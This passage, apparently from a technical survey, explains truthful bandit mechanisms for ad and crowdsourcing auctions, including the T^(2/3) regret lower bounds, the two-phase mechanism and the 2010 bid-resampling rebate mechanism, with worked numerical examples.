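The theorem assumes that the allocation rule is deterministic. Step 5 relies on this, because an ad must either get round t′ or not. If the auctioneer tosses coins, the payment may need to be right only on average over the tosses, and the resampling mechanism of 2010 relies on this. The obstacle remains if truthfulness must hold for every outcome of the coins, because each outcome then gives a deterministic mechanism that must itself be truthful.

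A rule is scale-free if multiplying all bids by the same number changes nothing, so it doesn't matter whether advertisers bid in dollars or cents. Bandit algorithms can meet this condition by dividing each bid by the highest bid. The proof needs it in step 2 to turn a change in both bids into a change in one.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if the mechanism has an entry price. Suppose that ad 2 gets round 1 if advertiser 2 bids at least 5, and also gets round 2 if the user clicks in round 1. Ad 1 gets every other round. Advertiser 2 pays 5 per click and advertiser 1 pays nothing. This mechanism is truthful for every click table, although round 1 is influential and advertiser 2's bid decides who gets it. It is not scale-free, because doubling both bids from 4 to 8 moves round 1 from ad 1 to ad 2.

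Non-degeneracy roughly requires that whatever happens at one bid also happens over a range of nearby bids. Babaioff and colleagues give a two-round counterexample in which the higher bidder gets both rounds. If the bids are equal, ad 1 gets round 1, and it gets round 2 only if the user clicks in round 1. Round 1 is therefore influential only when the bids tie.

The mechanism is nevertheless truthful. Its click curve differs from that of an ordinary auction only at a single bid, which does not change the area under the curve. The auctioneer can therefore charge the rival's bid for every click, as it would if ad 1 won all ties. Without the assumption, the results hold for almost all combinations of bids instead of all.

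The last assumption is that the mechanism is normalized. Without it, even the opening example has a solution. Advertiser 1 pays advertiser 2's bid, 2, for every click it gets, including a click in round 2 that it would have won by bidding one cent. The auctioneer can always compute this charge from the clicks it has seen.

Honest bidding is then optimal. An advertiser should outbid ad 2 to get as many clicks as it can if a click is worth more than 2 to it, and bid low to get as few as possible if a click is worth less. But if a click is worth 1 to advertiser 1, it may still get round 2 after bidding honestly, and then it pays 2 for a click worth 1. The auctioneer could compensate by paying it 2 in advance, but then an advertiser that got no clicks would keep the money.

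### More than two advertisers

With two advertisers, any change in a later round affects both, but with three or more, some may be unaffected, and their bids can safely affect the earlier round. The general theorem of Babaioff and colleagues accounts for this. It holds for any number of advertisers and doesn't require the rule to be scale-free.

A round is secured from an advertiser, at given bids, if that advertiser cannot change which ad is shown in that round by bidding more. An allocation rule is weakly separated if every round that is influential at some set of bids is secured, at those bids, from every advertiser it influences. A deterministic, non-degenerate allocation rule has a payment rule that makes it truthful and normalized if and only if the allocation rule is pointwise monotone and weakly separated. The proof follows the same steps as for two advertisers.

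A sale with three ads and two rounds shows the difference. If advertiser 3 bids more than both of the others, ad 3 gets both rounds. Otherwise ad 1 gets round 1, and round 2 goes to ad 1 if the user clicks and to ad 2 if not. When ad 1 gets round 1, its click affects advertisers 1 and 2. Neither can change who gets round 1 by bidding more, because advertiser 3 would still not outbid both of them. The rule is therefore weakly separated. It is also pointwise monotone, so the auctioneer can compute truthful payments.

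For example, if advertisers 1, 2 and 3 bid 3, 1 and 2 respectively, advertiser 1 pays 2 per click, because ad 1 would lose both rounds to ad 3 if advertiser 1 bid less than 2. But the rule is not exploration-separated, because advertiser 3's bid can determine who gets the influential round.

Under this rule, an advertiser can move a round from one rival to another by changing its own bid. Suppose advertisers 1, 2 and 3 bid 3, 3 and 5, so that ad 3 has round 1. If advertiser 2 raises its bid to 6, the round passes from ad 3 to ad 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that Babaioff and colleagues adapted from voting theory, rules this out by requiring that when an advertiser changes its bid, a round may pass to or from that advertiser but never between two others. The condition always holds when there are only two advertisers.

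Babaioff and colleagues showed that under this condition, weak separation and exploration separation are equivalent for rules that are also scale-free, pointwise monotone and non-degenerate. Their proof first shows that when two ads compete for a round, only the ratio of their bids matters.

Suppose a rule is weakly separated but its choice of ad in some influential round t still depends on the bids. Let X be the ad shown in that round. The proof shows that whether X is clicked must determine whether some later round t′ goes to X or to another ad, Y. Some advertiser can take round t from X by bidding more. Weak separation rules out Y's advertiser, because round t influences Y, so it must be the advertiser of a third ad, Z.

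If Z gets round t, the mechanism cannot see whether the user would have clicked X, so it must give round t′ to the same ad in both cases. Without Z's higher bid, round t′ would have gone to X in one case and to Y in the other. Since Z's bid cannot move a round between X and Y, round t′ must now go to Z. Z therefore has a lowest bid that takes round t′ from X in one case, and a lowest bid that takes it from Y in the other.

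These two bids must be equal. If they weren't, and Z bid between them, X's click would decide whether Z gets round t′, and Z could take round t by bidding more. Weak separation forbids this combination. But one of the two bids is a fixed multiple of X's bid and the other is a fixed multiple of Y's, so they can be equal only for particular ratios of X's bid to Y's. A non-degenerate rule would have to behave this way over a whole range of X's bids.

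It is hard to judge whether the condition is mild. A rule that tests all ads in a fixed rotation and then picks the winner satisfies it, but a rule that learns from every round usually does not. For example, if ad Z gets one extra early showing and the rest of the schedule moves back a round, a round that would have gone to X may go to Y. Babaioff and colleagues left open whether any fast-learning rule can satisfy both this condition and pointwise monotonicity.

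Adding a dummy advertiser whose ad never gets clicks does not remove the need for the condition. If a truthful mechanism for three advertisers learned faster than is possible for two, running it with two real advertisers and the dummy would seem to contradict the theorem for two. But the model requires an ad in every round, so whenever the mechanism picks the dummy, the auctioneer has to show one of the real ads instead. These extra showings can give their advertisers a reason to lie. An auctioneer who could leave the slot empty would not have this problem, but the theorem for two advertisers does not automatically carry over to such auctions.

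The case of three or more advertisers is therefore less settled than the case of two. The main theorem that Babaioff and colleagues presented in 2009 covers any number of advertisers but assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. The first open question in their 2013 version is whether slow learning is unavoidable for three or more advertisers without this assumption. Nobody appears to have answered it since.

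Later papers often leave the condition out. In *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024) say the resulting limit on learning speed applies to any deterministic truthful mechanism. Slivkins is a little more careful and calls testing first and then committing "essentially the only possible deterministic algorithm".

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) presents an auction for any number of advertisers that is truthful for every click table. It too separates learning from bidding, so it is not a counterexample. The auctioneer shows all ads in a fixed rotation for free, then stops learning and gives all remaining rounds to the ad with the best estimated value.

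The rotation lasts 8 n v_max² log T / Δ² rounds, where v_max is the highest possible value of a click and Δ is a tolerance that the auctioneer chooses. With three ads, a highest value of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a million rounds, the rotation lasts about 33,000 rounds. The title's claim of fast learning holds only if we ignore the welfare lost by showing an ad within Δ of the best. The mechanism is consistent with the theorem and does not answer the open question.

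Recent work still obtains exact truthfulness in the same way. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that buys services from producers with private costs. Its exactly truthful design tests producers without regard to their bids and then stops learning. A second design keeps learning but computes prices only from the early test rounds. This second design is only approximately truthful, because a producer's bid can still change what the platform learns later.

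Chen and colleagues also found a gap in a 2026 proof by Patra, Damle, Padala and Gujar, who designed an auction for choosing among providers of large language models. The proof treats the estimates of each provider's quality as independent of the bids, but the bids help decide which providers the platform tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proof does not establish exact truthfulness.

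## The price of separating learning from earning, 2009

An exploration-separated rule learns only in rounds where the bids don't affect which ad appears. It therefore cannot favour the high bidder while learning, or use the results of rounds that do favour the high bidder to improve later choices. UCB1, by contrast, learns about the leading ad while earning from it. In 2009, Babaioff and colleagues analysed the resulting loss in welfare, and Devanur and Kakade independently analysed the loss in revenue. Both groups found that the loss must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, whereas a bandit algorithm with honest bids keeps it to about √T.

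### A mechanism in two phases

A very simple deterministic mechanism comes close to this limit. Babaioff and colleagues took the policy of testing first and then committing, and added a price. In the test phase the auctioneer shows every ad T_0 times in rotation and charges nothing, where

T_0 = n^(−2/3) · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3).

The auctioneer then multiplies each ad's bid b_i by its number of test clicks c_i. The ad with the highest product gets all the remaining rounds, and for each click in those rounds its advertiser pays

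(highest b_j · c_j among the other ads) / c_i,

which is the lowest bid that would have won.

With two ads and a million rounds, T_0 is about 15,100, so testing both ads takes about 30,200 rounds, or 3% of the total. Suppose ad 1 gets 300 test clicks and has a bid of 2, while ad 2 gets 500 and has a bid of 1. Multiplying clicks by bid gives 600 for ad 1 and 500 for ad 2, so ad 1 wins the remaining rounds and its advertiser pays 500 / 300 ≈ 1.67 per click.

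Neither advertiser can gain by lying. The price of 1.67 depends on the test clicks and advertiser 2's bid, but not on advertiser 1's bid. If a click is worth 2 to advertiser 1, any bid above 1.67 earns advertiser 1 0.33 per click, and a lower bid would lose the remaining rounds. If a click were worth only 1.50, advertiser 1 would still have to bid above 1.67 to win, and would then lose 0.17 on every click. Advertiser 2 could win by bidding more than 600 / 500 = 1.20, but would then pay 1.20 for each click, which is worth only 1 to it. The free clicks in the test phase are the same whatever anyone bids. This reasoning doesn't involve click-through rates, so the mechanism is truthful for every click table.

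The exponent 2/3 comes from a balance between two losses. Suppose the auctioneer tests each of n ads m times, and let v_max be the highest possible value of a click. The test phase loses at most n · m · v_max. After m showings, an estimated click rate is typically off by about 1/√m, so the auctioneer may settle on an ad that is worth about v_max/√m less per showing than the best one, and lose that amount in up to T rounds. The total,

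n · m + T/√m (times v_max),

is smallest when the two terms are about equal. That happens at m = (T/n)^(2/3), where both are n^(1/3) T^(2/3). The extra factor (log T)^(1/3) in T_0 makes the estimates reliable with near certainty. It also enters the regret, which is at most of order v_max n^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3). Babaioff and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, with (log T)^(2/3).

### Why no separated rule learns faster

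An auctioneer needs a lot of testing to find the better of two almost equally good ads, but only a little when one advertiser bids much less than the other. A separated rule ignores the bids during testing, so it must test the same amount in both cases. Babaioff and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound from two families of instances with honest bids, each containing one instance for every ad i.

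| Family | Click-through rates | Values per click | Loss per showing of any ad other than i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 1/2 + ε for ad i, 1/2 for the others | v_max for all | ε · v_max |
| Lopsided values | 1/2 for all | v_max for advertiser i, v_max/2 for the others | v_max/4 |

For a given click table, a round is bid-independent if it shows the same ad whatever the bids. Let N_i be the number of bid-independent rounds that show ad i. Under a separated rule, every influential round is bid-independent, so only clicks in these rounds can affect later choices, including when to test again. N_i therefore does not depend on the bids. If all click rates are 1/2, the average of N_i is the same with equal bids as with lopsided ones.

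The next step limits what the auctioneer can learn from N_i showings. Let p be the probability distribution of the clicks in bid-independent rounds when all rates are 1/2, and let q be the distribution when ad i has a rate of 1/2 + ε. The relative entropy

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ),

where x runs over all possible click records, measures how easily the clicks give away which distribution produced them. It adds up round by round. A round that shows another ad contributes nothing, because that ad's rate is the same under p and q. A round that shows ad i contributes at most 4ε². The total is therefore at most 4ε² E[N_i], where the average is for rates of 1/2.

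By a standard inequality, the probability of any event differs between p and q by at most √(D/2), which here is at most ε√(2E[N_i]). Once the bids are fixed, the clicks in bid-independent rounds determine which ad appears in every round, so the inequality also limits how differently the rule can behave when ad i is better. Babaioff and colleagues omit the square root from this step, but the omission does not affect their conclusion.

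Now take two ads, and ask whether either gets at least 1/(32ε²) bid-independent rounds on average when all rates are 1/2.

If one does, the regret is large in the lopsided instance where the other ad is the valuable one. Each of those rounds loses v_max/4, so the regret is at least v_max/(128ε²).

If neither does, the rule's probabilities change by less than 1/4 when one ad becomes slightly better. In any round with equal bids and equal rates, at least one of the two ads appears with probability at most 1/2. In the close race where that ad is better, it appears with probability at most 3/4, and the rule loses ε · v_max at least a quarter of the time. One of the two ads must be in this position in at least half of the rounds, so the regret in its close race is at least

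(T/2) · (1/4) · ε · v_max = εT · v_max/8.

The proof can use any advantage ε, but a large one is easy to detect and missing a small one causes little loss. The two lower bounds are equal when ε³ = 1/(16T), and each is then about T^(2/3)/20 times v_max. With a million rounds this guarantees a loss of only about 500 v_max, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss grows with T than for estimating the loss in a particular sale. T^(2/3) is larger than √T by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 after a million rounds and about 32 after a billion.

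With three or more ads, the proof sets ε = (n/T)^(1/3) and compares the average total number of bid-independent rounds with R = β n^(1/3) T^(2/3), where β is a small constant. If the total exceeds R, some ad gets at most 1/n of these rounds. In the lopsided instance where that ad is the valuable one, at least two thirds of the bid-independent rounds lose v_max/4 each.

If the total is at most R, more than half of the ads get at most 2R/n bid-independent rounds each. A counting argument shows that more than half of the ads also appear with probability at most 4/5 in over a sixth of all rounds, so at least one ad has both properties. Its bid-independent rounds are too few to reveal an advantage of ε, so even when it is the best ad, it appears with probability at most 9/10 in those rounds where its probability was at most 4/5. The regret is then at least εT · v_max/60. In both cases the lower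 bound is of order v_max n^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the two-phase mechanism's regret except for the logarithm.

This bound applies to every deterministic separated rule. The characterization theorem extends it to truthful mechanisms, but relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives when there are three or more advertisers.

Babaioff and colleagues also prove a bound of order T^(2/3) for rules that are not scale-free, such as the mechanism with an entry price of 5. In that mechanism, ad 1 can never get the influential first round once advertiser 2 bids 5 or more. In general, when all bids are above the mechanism's highest threshold, at least one ad cannot be shown in each influential round. That ad may be the valuable one, so testing again loses value. This bound holds when values can be at least twice as high as the threshold, and it does not grow with the number of ads.

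### When one ad is clearly the best

When the best ad is worth δ · v_max more per showing than the second-best, UCB1 loses at most on the order of (n/δ) log T. Separated rules cannot take advantage of a clear lead in this way. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if a separated rule has worst-case regret of order T^γ for some γ below 1, then for every fixed δ up to 1/4 its regret on instances with a lead of δ is at least of order

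δ · v_max · T^λ for every λ below 2(1 − γ).

When γ = 2/3, the best possible worst-case rate, this gives almost T^(2/3) again. To keep its worst-case regret at T^(2/3), a rule must be able to detect advantages of about T^(−1/3), which takes about T^(2/3) showings. A separated rule must make these showings even if one advertiser bids far less than the other, and each showing of the inferior ad then loses δ · v_max.

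Suppose two ads each have a click rate of 1/2, and a click is worth 1 on the first ad and 0.50 on the second. In a million rounds, the two-phase mechanism shows the second ad about 15,100 times during testing and loses about 3,800 in click value. UCB1 shows it at most about 1,800 times and loses at most about 440. In a billion rounds, the two-phase mechanism loses about 430,000, while UCB1 loses at most about 660.

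A rule can test less if it accepts higher worst-case regret. With γ = 0.9, the theorem's lower bound is only about T^0.2 on instances with a clear lead. At γ = 1 the bound disappears, which allows the mechanism of Padmanabhan and colleagues to use a test phase of order log T. With a tolerance Δ of 0.1, that mechanism's ordinary regret, which also counts losses smaller than Δ, can come close to 100,000 over a million rounds.

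Padmanabhan and colleagues defend leaving out these losses on the grounds that the T^(2/3) bound relies on leads that shrink as T grows, which they consider unrealistic. The bound does rely on such leads, but the theorem about clear leads holds for a fixed δ. They also claim that UCB1 would have regret proportional to T if the lead were 1/T. This is wrong, because an algorithm that loses at most 1/T per round loses at most 1 over T rounds.

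### The same limit for revenue

Devanur and Kakade asked how much the auctioneer can earn. They did not compare the auction with one that collects the full value of the best ad, because even an auctioneer who knows the click rates cannot do that without knowing the advertisers' values. Their benchmark is a second-price auction with known click rates, which earns

T · (second-highest b_i μ_i)

on average. This is also what the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, the standard truthful prices for a welfare-maximizing auction, would bring in.

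Like the mechanism of Babaioff and colleagues, theirs has a free test phase followed by second prices, but it holds a new auction in each remaining round, so advertisers can change their bids when their values change. It also scores ads by the upper confidence bounds on their click rates instead of by their clicks. The second-highest score is then almost certainly at least as high as it would be with the true click rates, so revenue in these rounds falls short only to the extent that the auctioneer overestimates the winner's click rate. The total shortfall is at most of order b_max n^(1/3) T^(2/3) √(log(nT)), where b_max is the highest bid.

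Advertisers might join such an auction just for the free rounds. Devanur and Kakade suggest choosing the free rounds at random to prevent this. They also argue that truthfulness makes free rounds unavoidable.

Devanur and Kakade prove that for two advertisers no scale-free truthful auction can reduce the revenue shortfall below order T^(2/3). The proof uses two instances in which ad 1 always gets a click and a click on ad 2 is worth 1. Advertiser 1's value per click and ad 2's click rate are both 1/2 + δ in one instance and both 1/2 − δ in the other, with δ = T^(−1/3). The two ads are equally valuable in each instance, so the choice of ad does not affect welfare and the entire loss comes from prices.

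To earn the full second-price revenue in these instances, the auctioneer has to charge each winner its whole value. The truthful payment formula allows this only if the winner would get nothing with a slightly lower bid. The auctioneer must therefore know exactly which bids would tie, which requires knowing ad 2's click rate. To learn the rate precisely enough, it has to show ad 2 on the order of T^(2/3) times even when advertiser 1 has outbid advertiser 2. But advertiser 2 could have won those rounds with a lower bid, so its truthful payment for them is below its value.

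This result is stronger than its counterpart for welfare because it does not need the non-degeneracy assumption and still holds if the auction is truthful with a small constant error probability. Devanur and Kakade measure revenue only on the tables where the auction is truthful, since the auction could otherwise make up its losses by charging huge amounts on the rest. Gonen and Pavlov had hoped to combine fast learning with truthfulness that rarely fails, but this theorem rules that out for revenue.

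Devanur and Kakade call the factor T^(1/6) the "price of truthfulness". The comparison with √T is less direct for revenue than for welfare, because √T is the rate for a bandit algorithm whose advertisers pay their full value. Babaioff and colleagues remark that revenue-maximizing mechanisms have no clear counterpart among bandit algorithms. The result also assumes that advertisers plan ahead. Feng and colleagues study advertisers who care only about their profit in the current round. With such advertisers, an auction based on upper confidence bounds has a revenue regret of order √T.

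### Coin flips and adversarial clicks

Choosing at random among deterministic truthful mechanisms does not beat the limit, as long as truth must be the best bid for every outcome of the random draw. The bound for deterministic mechanisms is not enough to show this, because each mechanism might do badly on a different instance and the mixture might do reasonably well on all of them. Babaioff and colleagues prove it for mixtures of separated rules. They draw one of the 2n instances from their proof at random and show that every separated rule then has an average regret of order v_max n^(1/3) T^(2/3). The same must be true of any mixture of these rules, so the mixture does badly on at least one instance. Devanur and Kakade reach the same conclusion for revenue.

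If truthful bidding only has to be optimal on average over the mechanism's coin flips, randomization does help. Babaioff and colleagues showed this in 2009 for adversarial clicks, where an opponent who knows the rule fills in the whole click table before the sale. Regret is the difference between the value of the best single ad in hindsight and the value the mechanism achieves. With two advertisers who value clicks equally, the opponent can predict which ad a deterministic rule will show in each round and enter a 0 for that ad and a 1 for the other, so the rule never gets a click.

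Their mechanism adapts an existing bandit algorithm called PSIM. It divides the sale into

P = (log n)^(1/3) · (T/n)^(2/3)

phases. In each phase the auctioneer picks n rounds at random and uses them to test every ad once. Each ad has a weight, which starts at 1 and grows by a factor (1 + ε)^(b_i/v_max) whenever the ad gets a click in a test round, with ε = (n log n / T)^(1/3). In all other rounds the auctioneer draws an ad with probability proportional to its weight at the start of the phase, and ignores the click when updating the weights. With two ads and a million rounds, there are about 5,600 phases of 179 rounds each. Two rounds in each phase are tests, and a test click raises the highest bidder's weight by about 1.1%.

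Let γ_i(x) be the probability that ad i appears in a given non-test round if its advertiser bids x. A higher bid never lowers this probability. It depends only on clicks in test rounds, so the auctioneer can calculate it for every possible bid. Test clicks are free, and for a click in any other round the advertiser pays

b_i − (1/γ_i(b_i)) ∫₀^{b_i} γ_i(x) dx.

Suppose the probability in some round is a quarter of the bid, for bids up to 4. The price per click is then half the bid. An advertiser whose clicks are worth 2, and whose ad would get a click in that round, can expect the following:

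| Bid | Chance of getting the round | Price per click | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.50 | 0.375 |

The auctioneer does not need to know whether a user would have clicked an ad that was not shown. If the ad is shown, the auctioneer sees whether the user clicks and charges for a click. Otherwise, the advertiser pays nothing. For every click table, the average payment over the coin flips is exactly the correct one. The price is always between zero and the bid, so honest advertisers never lose money and the auctioneer never pays anyone.

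The regret is at most of order v_max (n log n)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Bandit algorithms for adversarial clicks achieve regret of about √(nT) when bids are honest, and in 2013 Babaioff and colleagues listed the gap as an open question. Their payment method requires an allocation rule that ignores all clicks outside randomly chosen test rounds, which the lower-regret algorithms do not do. The 2010 resampling method does not immediately apply to these algorithms either, because it needs a monotone allocation rule and bandit researchers had not designed their algorithms with bids in mind. *Monotone multi-armed bandit allocations* (Slivkins, 2011) posed the design of algorithms under this kind of constraint as a new problem for bandit researchers. No later paper appears to have closed the gap for adversarial clicks, and no known lower bound rules out regret of order √T.

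### Logarithmic regret in a crowdsourcing auction

In *A Deterministic MAB Mechanism for Crowdsourcing with Logarithmic Regret and Immediate Payments* (2016), Jain, Ghalme and colleagues give a deterministic mechanism that does achieve regret of order log T by the ordinary measure. A requester has T small tasks, such as labelling images, to give to a pool of workers. Each worker i has a private cost c_i per task and completes a task successfully with an unknown probability q_i, the worker's quality. A success is worth M to the requester, so the best worker has the highest M · q_i − c_i.

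CrowdUCB replaces q_i with its upper confidence bound and c_i with the bid, then picks the worker with the highest score. To run fewer auctions, it gives that worker the longest block of tasks for which they would still have the highest score after failing every one. Each task therefore goes to the same worker as under UCB1, and the regret is the same.

For each task, the requester immediately pays the winner the highest cost at which the winner would still match the second-best score, assuming the winner's success rate stays as estimated. The winner's own bid does not affect this amount.

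This does not contradict the 2009 lower bounds, because Jain and colleagues weaken truthfulness. In CrowdUCB, honesty is a worker's best strategy only if the other workers are honest too. Jain and colleagues also assume that workers do not know the number of tasks or which future tasks they will complete successfully, and that each worker believes the requester's current estimate of that worker's quality. They consider these assumptions realistic for anonymous online workers, and object that the 2009 proofs require protection against a manipulator who can see the future.

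Even under these assumptions, the proof of truthfulness has a weak point. A worker who asks for too much may lose the next block to a rival. If the rival then does poorly, the rival's score falls, and the worker earns more per task later. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a worker who does not know how many tasks remain will not give up a certain profit for an uncertain one. That argument depends on workers' attitude to risk, and a worker who expects thousands more tasks might well give up the certain profit.

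If workers know their own quality, the truthfulness guarantee becomes approximate. A worker can gain at most on the order of M · B · (log T)^(3/2) by lying, where B is the longest block the requester allows. The gain per task shrinks to zero as T grows, but the total gain may keep growing, as it may in the mechanism of Nazerzadeh and colleagues. Jain and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic mechanism for this setting can have low regret and be truthful whatever the other workers bid.

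## Resampling the bids, 2010

The 2009 mechanism for adversarial clicks can handle hidden clicks because its allocation rule ignores every click outside a few random test rounds. In 2010 Babaioff and colleagues found a method without this restriction. It turns any monotone allocation rule into a truthful mechanism, runs the rule once, and computes all payments from the clicks in that run. The drawbacks are that the auctioneer occasionally replaces an advertiser's bid with a lower one, and that honest bidding is best only on average over the auctioneer's random choices.

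### A refund that is right on average

Myerson's payment is the full bid for every click, minus the area under the advertiser's click curve up to its bid. The auctioneer knows the first part, b · C(b), and only the area depends on how many clicks the advertiser would have received at lower bids. If payments have to be correct only on average, the auctioneer can charge the full bid for every click and refund a random amount whose mean equals the area.

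Such a refund requires the height of the curve at only one random point. The auctioneer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and b, finds out how many clicks C(u) a bid of u would have brought, and refunds b · C(u). The expected refund is the curve's average height times its width, which is the area under it, as required.

The advertiser in the earlier example would get no clicks with a bid below 1, 40 with a bid from 1 up to 2, and 100 with a higher bid. If it bids 3, its full charge is 300. The random point is equally likely to fall in each third of the range from 0 to 3, so the refund is 0, 120 or 300. The average refund is 140 and the average payment is 160, the same as under the exact formula.

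Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents*, used this estimate for auctions in which each bidder wants a particular bundle of items. A bidder's chance of winning can have exponentially many steps as its bid rises, so computing the area exactly might take too long. In their version only winners pay, and the price is often negative, so the auctioneer pays the winner.

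With n bidders, this method runs the allocation rule n + 1 times, once for the outcome and once for each bidder's refund. Ilya Segal pointed out to Babaioff and colleagues that two runs are enough. The second run computes a refund for one bidder chosen at random, and the auctioneer multiplies it by n to keep each bidder's expected refund the same.

An ad auction does not allow even a second run, because running the rule means showing ads to users.

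### Lowering the bid in the actual sale

The auctioneer can instead run the experiment during the sale itself. With a small probability r, it replaces the advertiser's bid b with a uniform draw from 0 to b before running the rule. Otherwise it keeps the bid. The advertiser pays b for every click. If the auctioneer lowered the bid, it also refunds b · C / r, where C is the number of clicks in the actual sale. Dividing by r compensates for paying the refund in only a fraction r of sales.

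This version is not truthful. The refund has the right mean for the original rule, but advertisers now face a rule that sometimes lowers their bids. Suppose there is a single click, r = 0.1, and the original rule gives the advertiser the click if its bid is at least 1. With a bid b ≥ 1, the advertiser now wins with probability 1 − 0.1/b, so the average full charge is b − 0.1. The average refund is b − 1. The average payment is therefore 0.9 for any such bid, but a higher bid wins more often. An advertiser whose click is worth 2 makes an average profit of 1.00 by bidding 2 and 1.08 by bidding 10.

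To repair this, the auctioneer could estimate the area under the click curve of the modified rule. After drawing a lower bid b′, it would put b′ through the same procedure, so b′ would also have a small chance of being lowered. But this changes the rule again, and the refund is still correct only for the previous version. After k such repairs, the rule in use differs from the rule for which the refund is correct only if k + 1 lowerings occur in a row, which has probability r^(k+1). Babaioff and colleagues therefore looked for a "fixed point" of this process, a procedure whose refund is correct for the rule it creates.

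### The recursive procedure and its proof

The 2010 mechanism can lower a bid any number of times. The auctioneer keeps an advertiser's bid b with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it draws b′ uniformly between 0 and b and repeats the procedure on b′ until it keeps a bid. At r = 0.1 this takes about 0.11 draws per advertiser on average. The auctioneer does this independently for each advertiser, runs the allocation rule once on the resulting bids, and charges each advertiser its original bid for every click. An advertiser whose bid was lowered gets a refund of b · C / r, where C is its number of clicks, regardless of how many draws there were.

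Let A(u) be the average number of clicks that an advertiser gets in this modified auction by bidding u, with the other advertisers' bids fixed. Truthfulness requires that A be monotone and that the average payment equal Myerson's payment for A.

The new rule is monotone because the original rule is. The procedure multiplies the bid by a random factor that does not depend on the bid, so for any fixed coin flips, a higher bid leads to a higher modified bid and leaves the others' modified bids unchanged. The original rule then gives the advertiser at least as many clicks, so the average over coin flips cannot fall.

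For the payment, suppose that the auctioneer lowers the bid and that the first draw is u. From then on, it treats u exactly as it would treat an advertiser who had bid u in the first place. The average number of clicks is therefore A(u). Because u is uniform between 0 and b, the average over all first draws is

(1/b) ∫₀^b A(u) du.

The refund is b/r times the number of clicks, and the auctioneer pays it with probability r. Its mean is therefore ∫₀^b A(u) du, the area under the curve of the modified auction. The average full charge is b · A(b), so the average payment is

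b · A(b) − ∫₀^b A(u) du,

which is Myerson's payment for A. The auctioneer never computes the area. Babaioff and colleagues call this implicit payment computation.

### A single draw

The repeated draws can be replaced with one. After one or more lowerings, the modified bid is b times a product of uniform random numbers, one per lowering. The negative logarithm of a uniform number has the same distribution as the wait for a bus when buses arrive at random, on average one per minute. The negative logarithm of the product is therefore distributed as the total wait for several buses, one per lowering. Each lowering is the last with probability 1 − r, so buses that mark a last lowering arrive at a rate of 1 − r per minute. The wait for the first of them is distributed as −log(γ)/(1 − r), where γ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the lowered bid can be drawn as b times γ^(1/(1−r)).

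Babaioff and colleagues prove the same result by comparing procedures with a limited number of lowerings. The refund depends only on whether the auctioneer lowered the bid, so it doesn't matter what the intermediate draws were, as Shnayder and colleagues observed in 2012. The complete mechanism is short:

1. Every advertiser submits a bid b_i.
2. For each advertiser independently, the auctioneer sets χ_i = 1 with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it draws γ_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets χ_i = γ_i^(1/(1−r)).
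3. The auctioneer runs the allocation rule once, with χ_i · b_i in place of b_i, and counts the clicks C_i.
4. Advertiser i pays b_i · C_i if χ_i = 1, and b_i · C_i · (1 − 1/r) if χ_i < 1.

The factor 1 − 1/r is negative, so an advertiser whose bid the auctioneer lowered receives money if its ad gets any clicks. Babaioff and colleagues call the refund, b_i · C_i / r, the rebate.

The factor can also be derived without the recursion. Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, studied all the ways of randomly changing bids that work for every bounded monotone rule with a single run. Let f_u(x) be the probability density of the modified bid x when the advertiser bids u. They proved that the payment has to be b · C times

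1 − (1/b) ∫₀^b f_u(x)/f_b(x) du.

The modified rule must also be monotone on average, and the integral must be finite. The integral measures how often lower bids lead to the modified bid x, relative to how often b does. The clicks from a sale at x are evidence about all those lower bids, so the refund must weight those clicks by the integral.

In the single-draw procedure, f_u(x) = r(1−r) x^(−r) u^(r−1) for every bid u above x. Integrating this over u from x to b gives (1−r)((b/x)^r − 1). An advertiser who bids exactly x keeps that bid with probability 1 − r, which adds 1 − r, for a total of (1−r)(b/x)^r. Dividing by f_b(x) gives b/r, so the factor is 1 − 1/r, which does not depend on x.

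For the procedure that lowers a bid only once, the same formula gives the factor 2 − 1/r − ln(b/x). A single uniform lowering can therefore be truthful after all, if the refund grows as the drawn bid falls. In the example with one click and a bid of 2, this raises the average payment from 0.9 to 0.969, the correct amount for that procedure. The formula also rules out r = 0, where the refund would have to be infinite because an auctioneer who never lowers a bid learns nothing about lower bids.

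### A worked example

Suppose again that there is one click, which the advertiser wins if the rule receives a bid of at least 1. The advertiser's value and bid are both 2, and r = 0.1. If the auctioneer lowers the bid, the advertiser still wins when 2γ^(1/0.9) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.536. This happens with probability 0.464.

| What happens to the bid | Probability | Click | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
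| stays at 2 | 0.9000 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| falls, but not below 1 | 0.0464 | yes | −18 | 20 |
| falls below 1 | 0.0536 | no | 0 | 0 |

The advertiser wins the click with probability 0.9 + 0.0464 = 0.946. The average payment is 0.9 × 2 − 0.0464 × 18 = 0.965.

Myerson's formula gives the same result. In the modified auction, a bid u of 1 or more wins with probability 1 − 0.1 · u^(−0.9), and a lower bid never wins. The area under this curve from 0 to 2 is 2 − 2^0.1 = 0.928. The payment is therefore 2 × 0.946 − 0.928 = 0.965.

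The original rule would have charged 1 for a certain click, leaving the advertiser a profit of 1. Here the average profit is 0.928, and other bids earn less:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average payment | Average profit if the click is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1.5 | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.965 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 1.005 | 0.921 |

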